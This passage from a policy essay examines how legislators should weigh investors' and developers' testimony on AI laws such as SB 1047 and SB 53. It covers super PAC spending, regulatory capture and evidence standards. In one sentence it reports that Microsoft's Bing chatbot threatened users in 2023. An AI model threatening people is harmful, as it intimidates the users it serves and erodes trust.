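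The study can't show whether investors behave like other businesses, because none of the six commenter types in the table is specific to investors. The researchers assigned types mostly by commenters' main economic activity. A venture capital firm would presumably count as a business and NVCA as a trade association.

Andreessen Horowitz's letter on SB 1047 shows how a count of citations can mislead. It has 42 footnotes, a lot for 14 pages, but only one cites an academic study. Most of the others cite the bill, court cases, statutes and news articles. The firm cited its own earlier comment to a federal agency as support for the benefits of open models. It also confused fine-tuning with training in the passage on thresholds, even though that passage has ten footnotes.

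### Leading the Future's election spending

Andreessen Horowitz and its founders also fund election campaigns through Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. These donations aren't testimony and don't affect whether a claim about startups is true, but they do suggest how much the donors think is at stake. They may also affect how carefully legislators listen, because legislators, unlike agency officials, have to win elections.

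When the group launched in August 2025, Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that it had $100 million and planned to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. Its leaders say they support candidates who want a "national regulatory framework", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. By 2026 much of the dispute was about preemption, or whether Congress should override the states' AI laws with a single federal law. The claim that differing state laws will slow the industry down is a prediction, so it is harder to check than a claim that two state laws conflict.

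Reports of the group's finances differ because it passes most of its money to affiliated committees, one for each party, and anyone who adds up all the committees' spending can count the same dollar twice.

| Measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by the whole network, by its own count, by spring 2026 | Over $140 million | Axios |
| Received by the main committee to 14 October 2026 | $76.0 million | Federal filings |
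| Passed on by the main committee to other committees by then | $47 million | Federal filings |
| Spent by the network on the midterms | At least $54 million | News report |
| Of which, on primaries | $27.4 million | TechCrunch |
| Of which, on general-election races by 26 October | $7.4 million | The Intercept |

The figures from federal filings come from Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), and the midterm total comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* relays TechCrunch's figure, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays The Intercept's. The last two amounts are well below $54 million. Spending on state races, late advertising and running costs may explain the difference.

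About $75 million of the main committee's $76 million came from two sources. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders supplied all of the $25 million that the committee raised in the first quarter of 2026. Donors to another part of the network are harder to trace because it includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to name them. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says breaks federal disclosure rules.

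The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, and both networks then became more cautious. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

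In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future had backed won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. The success rate is a poor measure of the group's influence, because many of the winners had safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same problem with the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most, more than $4.1 million, on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, including Wiener, who was elected to Congress.

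Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to the group after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said in October that he wouldn't give again.

Andreessen and Horowitz gave far more to politics than Leading the Future received. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the two investors' contributions over the two-year election cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Each also gave $2.5 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, according to December filings described in the Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). It would be wrong to count all of this as spending on AI policy, since both men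 have other interests, including cryptocurrency.

Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign. Its spokesman pointed out after the midterms that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes, which makes a federal safety law much easier to block than to enact. But a national law overriding the states' rules would also need 60 votes.

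## Whether investors' testimony on AI rules should be treated the same way

Investors in AI companies sometimes tell legislators that a safety law will drive developers out of the state that passes it. Andreessen Horowitz said this about SB 1047, and an investor could say it about almost any state law. The investor has money at stake, and nobody can check the prediction in advance. This makes the claim a good test of whether regulators' methods for weighing testimony about drugs, chemicals, cars and tobacco also work for investors' testimony.

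### One prediction, step by step

A legislator would begin with Andreessen Horowitz's stake. The firm volunteered that it had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. She would also need to know how many of them train models big enough for the law to cover, how many have their staff in California, and whether the firm owns shares in any company that would gain if the covered companies left. She should ask whether any of those companies helped write the testimony.

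Then she should find out what "leave" means. A company can move its official headquarters, its engineers or its training runs, or it can stay where it is and stop selling to Californians. California loses little if a company moves its official headquarters to Texas and keeps its engineers in San Francisco, but it loses a lot if the engineers go.

Suppose a developer with 2,000 employees in California would spend $10 million a year complying with the law. Moving would cost $50,000 per employee, or $100 million, even if everyone agreed to go. If moving freed the company from the whole law, it would take ten years to recover that cost. If the state could still enforce half of the duties against anyone who sells there, it would take 20 years. If the law applied in full to every developer that does business in California, moving would save nothing.

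The legislator can ask for each of these numbers. Investors can estimate compliance costs from the companies they own, and may be able to estimate moving costs if any of those companies have moved offices before. How much of the law a company could escape by moving is a legal question that the legislature can often settle by changing the text. The calculation is less useful for companies that don't exist yet, since their founders can start in Texas at little extra cost. If investors think the law will mainly change where people start companies, they should say so, since that is a different prediction and probably a more plausible one.

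An investor may also have some control over whether its prediction comes true, much as carmakers partly control how fast their braking systems improve. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms that enable companies to capture AI regulation. One is "economic coercion of government", which the paper limits to explicit threats. The statement "These companies will leave if you pass this" is a threat if the speaker can make them leave, and a forecast if the speaker is an outsider. The same statement from a venture capital firm with seats on their boards is somewhere in between. A threat is some evidence of intentions, but the legislator should ask whether the company would lose money by carrying it out.

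The legislator's staff could then check how similar forecasts turned out. They could list earlier California laws that drew warnings of an exodus, such as the privacy law that Wiener mentioned, and find out what happened after each. They should also list bills that the state dropped or weakened after such warnings, and mark those outcomes as unknown. SB 1047 belongs in that group because the governor vetoed it.

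Until someone compiles that list, nobody knows how often these witnesses predict departures that don't happen, so the legislator can't calculate precisely how much to discount their testimony. But she can try several false-alarm rates and see whether her decision changes. She can also ask, as Mr Justice Green did with the tobacco companies' evidence, whether the law would still be worth passing if the witness were right.

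A legislature doesn't have to explain itself, but a committee could publish its reasons anyway. They might read:

> The firm predicts that covered developers will leave, but it has not told us how many of its companies the bill covers. Moving would take ten years to pay for itself, based on the costs the firm gave us. We have given the prediction little weight and added a clause that applies the bill to every developer doing business here. We would reconsider if the firm showed us plans its companies had made to move because of the bill.

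These reasons don't mention the firm's profits. The stake led the committee to ask for the figures, and the discount follows from the answers.

### What SB 53 can show so far

California later passed a milder law, SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. It requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law took effect in January 2026, and some of the predictions about SB 1047 can be compared with its text.

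| Prediction about SB 1047 | Relevant part of SB 53 | What follows so far |
|---|---|---|
| It would cover startups | The heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue | Those duties miss nearly all startups; the lighter ones could reach a startup that trains a very large model |
| Developers could go to jail for misjudging a risk | Civil penalties only | The prediction doesn't carry over |
| It could amount to a ban on open models | No shutdown requirement | The main reason for the prediction is gone |
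| Developers would leave California | New reporting duties, but no compulsory outside audit | Too early to judge |
| China would take the lead | The same | Too early to judge, and hard to attribute to one state's law at any time |

Even a complete list of departures would be of little use yet, because the law covers so few companies. Suppose it covers eight developers in California, and each has a 3 percent chance of leaving in any year for reasons unrelated to the law. The chance that at least one leaves is then about 22 percent within a year (1 − 0.97⁸) and about 52 percent within three years. A single departure would therefore be weak evidence that the law drove a developer away.

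A first year with no departures would also be weak evidence. If the law doubled each company's chance of leaving to 6 percent, the chance that none of the eight left in the first year would be 0.94⁸, or about 61 percent. Companies also need time to plan a move, and those that dislike SB 53 have a reason to wait to see whether Congress overrides it. Because SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 did, developers could stay under SB 53 even if the investors had been right about SB 1047.

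The state could collect better evidence than a list of departures by recording where covered developers employ their engineers and advertise new jobs, then comparing the trend with that of California software companies the law doesn't cover. High rents and taxes would affect both groups, so a gap that opened after January 2026 would be stronger evidence of the law's effect than a decline in both. Legislators could also ask investors to restate the prediction with a number and a date, for example that two covered developers will move most of their engineers by the end of 2029. Investors who agreed would begin a record of forecasts, which this industry lacks.

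### How far investors resemble the four industries

Investors, like drug companies and carmakers, have a direct financial stake. They also have private information. A venture capital firm may see the accounts of dozens of startups and know how long each can operate before it runs out of money, which few officials know. If a bill required a $1 million audit, the firm could say how many of its companies couldn't afford one and prove it with their accounts. An investor may be the best witness available on questions like this, and an official who has seen the accounts has little reason to discount the answer.

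Investors don't have to obey the rule themselves, so their interests are harder to infer. A carmaker that must fit new brakes will nearly always prefer a cheaper standard. An investor cares about the value of everything it owns, which can include companies that compete with each other. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists the large technology companies that had invested in leading AI developers by 2023. Microsoft had backed both OpenAI and Inflection AI. Nvidia had backed Inflection, Cohere and Hugging Face. Alphabet had backed Anthropic while also owning Google DeepMind, so it was both a regulated party and an investor in a rival.

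Suppose an investor owns $200 million of a developer that a law covers and $300 million of a smaller rival that it doesn't. The law would cut the value of the first holding by 10 percent and raise the second by 5 percent. The investor would lose $20 million on the first and gain $15 million on the second, a net loss of $5 million. If the second holding were worth $500 million, the investor would gain $5 million overall, and its opposition to the law would count as a statement against interest. A legislator who knew only about the first holding would overestimate the investor's loss in the first case and wrongly expect a loss in the second.

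Investors also seldom hold safety data about a product. The FDA can ask a drug company for patient records, but a venture capital firm probably has no comparable records on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The legislator would have to get that information from the developer. She can ask the investor for any research on the law's likely cost that it did before buying its shares. A firm that warned legislators of ruin but told its own backers that the cost was minor would have to explain the contradiction.

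Also, no court has found a record of deception among investors in AI like the one Judge Kessler found among tobacco companies. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and nine raised the problem of AI developers withholding information. One interviewee's example was that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. That is a reason to require more disclosure from developers, but it falls well short of proven fraud and doesn't concern investors' own conduct.

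The table sorts the treatments from earlier industries by whether they need proof of misconduct.

| Treatment | Suitable for investors now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of holdings and funding | Yes | The direction of the stake depends on what the investor owns |
| Checking figures, quotations and legal claims | Yes | An official can ask anyone for a source |
| Correcting forecasts by their record | Yes, once there is a record | The method applies to any forecaster |
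| Requesting internal documents | For specific claims | An investor who cites its companies' costs should show them; a general search needs stronger grounds |
| Keeping an investor from voting on an advisory panel | Yes, if the advice could change the value of its shares | This is an ordinary conflict rule and accuses nobody |
| Restricting officials' contact with all investors | No | Tobacco regulators had proof of misconduct across the industry before they did this |

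A person's title may not show that they are an investor. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI developer. He then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. An official who knew him only as a former minister might have taken him for a neutral expert.

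### Witnesses who favour the rules

Developers sometimes ask for regulation. OpenAI called for more of it in 2023, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed offered several explanations. Some companies may sincerely want to protect public safety. Others may want to turn what they already do into law, which requires nothing new of them and forces competitors to catch up. Only three experts discussed companies using AI rules to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered much. One said that building regulatory barriers made little sense when a training run could cost a billion dollars, presumably because the expense already keeps most competitors out.

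Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requirements to assess and document risks wouldn't burden developers much, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding parts. The burden may well be small for those three. But we would also expect that if large developers were supporting rules that are cheap for them and expensive for others. To find out whether the rules would be expensive for others, a legislator should ask a smaller company or its investors what compliance would cost a developer that hasn't started.

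A regulator should also compare a supporter's public statements with its private ones. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly favour regulating general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private. One interviewee, a congressional staffer, said that trade associations generally lobbied against any such rules. A developer that endorses a bill should therefore say whether its trade association opposes it.

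Firms that would sell compulsory audits have a stake that changes over time. Before a law passes, they gain by exaggerating the need for audits and understating the price, as a supplier of brake parts might. Once the law is in force, they compete for clients and may gain by being lenient. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies, and acknowledges the risk that these regulators will help their customers evade the government's goals. In return, the government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. A legislator who hears from a would-be auditor can ask for a binding price and a sample report. After a few years, she can ask how many clients failed their audits.

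Ball (2025) makes a related proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, which would benefit them and their investors. Ball lists his affiliations on the first page, including a fellowship at Fathom, an AI policy organisation whose staff he thanks. Many witnesses disclose less, but a reader would still want to know who funds the organisations. His acknowledgements name both a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and a co-founder of Anthropic, so his contacts alone would be a poor guide to whose side he is on.

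Regulators need to ask the same questions about nonprofits. Jaan Tallinn's early investment in Anthropic, for example, doesn't establish whether his money pushes the groups he has funded toward or against strict rules. A strict law could lower the value of Anthropic's shares by raising the company's costs, or increase their value by hurting competitors more. If a group supports a law that would cost its donor money, the donor's stake is a reason to believe the group more.

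The Brookings Institution, which published the Vipra and Korinek paper, discloses that it receives support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. The two economists warn that large developers may lobby strategically to keep rivals out, but still conclude that government may need to regulate makers of the most advanced models somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety and pricing. Those four donors seem unlikely to have wanted that conclusion, so the funding gives little reason to doubt it. The disclosure also says that no donation influenced the findings. Readers can't check that assurance, but they can use the donors' names to judge whether the conclusion serves the donors' interests.

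Academics can have undisclosed stakes as well. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers, called for strong evidence before governments made major commitments. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. A legislator who counted the article as the view of 17 disinterested professors would have been mistaken, though the undisclosed ties don't make its argument wrong.

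### Whether regulation itself invites capture

People on both sides of the debate over AI rules accuse their opponents of regulatory capture. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies were influencing policy by setting the agenda, for example by telling officials that regulation would make the US lose an "AI arms race" with China. Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured US policy. The interviews took place in early 2024, before SB 53 existed, and none of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

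Birhane and colleagues are more pessimistic. They labelled 100 news articles and found 249 instances of the capture mechanisms on their list. The most common justification, which appeared in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. But they chose the first 25 articles from a collection about capture, and lobbying appeared in 40 percent of these, compared with 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. Two people labelled each article separately before agreeing on a final version, and in 35 cases their initial labels didn't overlap at all. The researchers say they didn't measure the extent of capture.

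A legislator should be especially careful with the category for arguments about innovation. A count of news articles would not distinguish a true claim that a law will stifle innovation from a false one, so she still has to test the claim.

Some scholars accept that industry influences rules and conclude that there should be fewer rules. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws about a particular technology are prone to capture because a few large companies have a lot to gain from shaping them, while the cost to everyone else is spread too thinly for people to organise. He says the companies that help write the rules then use them to keep competitors out, and that legislators can't know enough about a fast-changing technology to write good rules. He would rely mostly on general law, such as the law of fraud and the right to sue for injuries, which judges can apply to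 new cases. Ball also opposes a single central regulator, but he doubts that policing harmful uses of AI would be enough and prefers the system of competing certifiers he proposes.

Dickinson's argument about incentives is a good reason to expect large developers to try to shape any AI agency. It doesn't show that courts would resist them better, since a company with expensive lawyers has an advantage there too. The history of tobacco partly supports him, because lawsuits rather than regulators forced the industry to release its documents. But the release came decades after the companies learned that smoking was dangerous, and it depended on their having put what they knew in writing.

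Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers now advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because a plaintiff's lawyer may show the document to a jury. If developers follow that advice, the courts Dickinson trusts will have less evidence. A law that requires developers to keep and publish safety records would help those courts, and it would give companies fewer agency decisions to influence than a licensing system would.

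### Whether demanding strong evidence favours delay

If legislators demand proof for every claim, an unregulated industry stays unregulated while they wait, so a standard that applies equally to both sides can still favour the side that wants no law. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. Developers hold much of the evidence about those risks.

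Casper and colleagues give several reasons why the available evidence may understate the danger. Developers choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some harms, such as subtle bias, are harder to measure than others. A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded. A few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence of safety, just as a year without departures would be weak evidence that SB 53 is harmless to California.

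They also place a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047 beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three do sound alike, but that doesn't show the letter was wrong, because people who are right to ask for more evidence use the same words as people who are stalling.

Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. The 17 researchers whose disclosures they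 criticised had asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, so the two groups may disagree less than it seems.

SB 53 is mostly a process law by this definition. Its requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents resemble some of the 15 policies for producing evidence that Casper and colleagues recommend. Investors who say there is too little evidence to regulate AI therefore have a weaker argument against SB 53 than against a law that would stop a model's release.

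Investors still have two reasonable replies, that reporting has a cost and that it could lead to lawsuits and stricter rules. On cost, Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible" but give no figures, and a legislator should ask for some, just as she would ask an investor who predicted ruin. On the second reply, they answer that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded people to adopt them. This is a good answer about legislation but less reassuring about lawsuits, since a plaintiff could use the documents as soon as they existed. Casper and colleagues want courts to compare developers' safety records, hoping this will make companies more careful. The investors are probably right that some developers would face more liability, and the disagreement is over whether that would be bad.

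Legislators can ask for stronger evidence when a mistaken rule would do more harm. A ban on an AI model needs a much stronger case than a reporting duty, because banning a harmless model could destroy a company, while a useless reporting duty wastes some staff time and is easy to repeal. Investors who predict harm from a law should likewise need stronger evidence when they ask for bigger changes to it. A prediction that would justify exempting small companies might not justify dropping the law altogether.

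Tran and colleagues see a conflict between industry's calls for evidence-based AI policy and how little evidence businesses cite in their own comments. A legislator could raise this conflict with any witness who asks for more evidence than they have provided.

### What the right to petition allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, which limits what officials can do to a witness they distrust. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court considered a railroad publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The railroads had made much of the campaign look like the work of independent groups. The Court disapproved of the deception but held that antitrust law didn't forbid it, because the railroads were trying to influence the government. The same protection covers an investor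 who lobbies against a law to protect its shares and a developer who lobbies for one to burden a rival.

A legislature therefore can't fine a venture capital firm for predicting an exodus that never happened, and officials can't open an investigation to punish it for speaking. Witnesses can still be prosecuted for lying under oath, but not for an honest forecast that turns out wrong.

In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require policymakers to listen or respond to the public. Agencies must consider comments because Congress requires them to. A legislator may give testimony little weight, publish her reasons or decline a meeting. Discounting all investors' testimony would probably be legal, but it would be a poor way to find out what is true.

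Disclosure rules are also mostly safe. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Court let Congress require paid lobbyists to reveal who was paying them. But in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down a California rule that made every charity give the state the names of its major donors. The state had collected donor names from tens of thousands of charities and seldom used them to investigate fraud, and the justices wanted a closer fit between what the state demanded and what it needed.

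A legislature that wants to know whether a nonprofit's donors own AI shares could ask a narrow question, such as who paid for the testimony. That would be easiest to defend in court, but it would miss donors who gave general grants. A question about every donor would include them but might be struck down in court. As a compromise, the legislature could ask groups that testify on either side of an AI bill to name any large donor they know to have a significant holding in a company the bill would affect. Courts haven't ruled on a rule like this, and some donors would probably give through intermediaries to avoid it.
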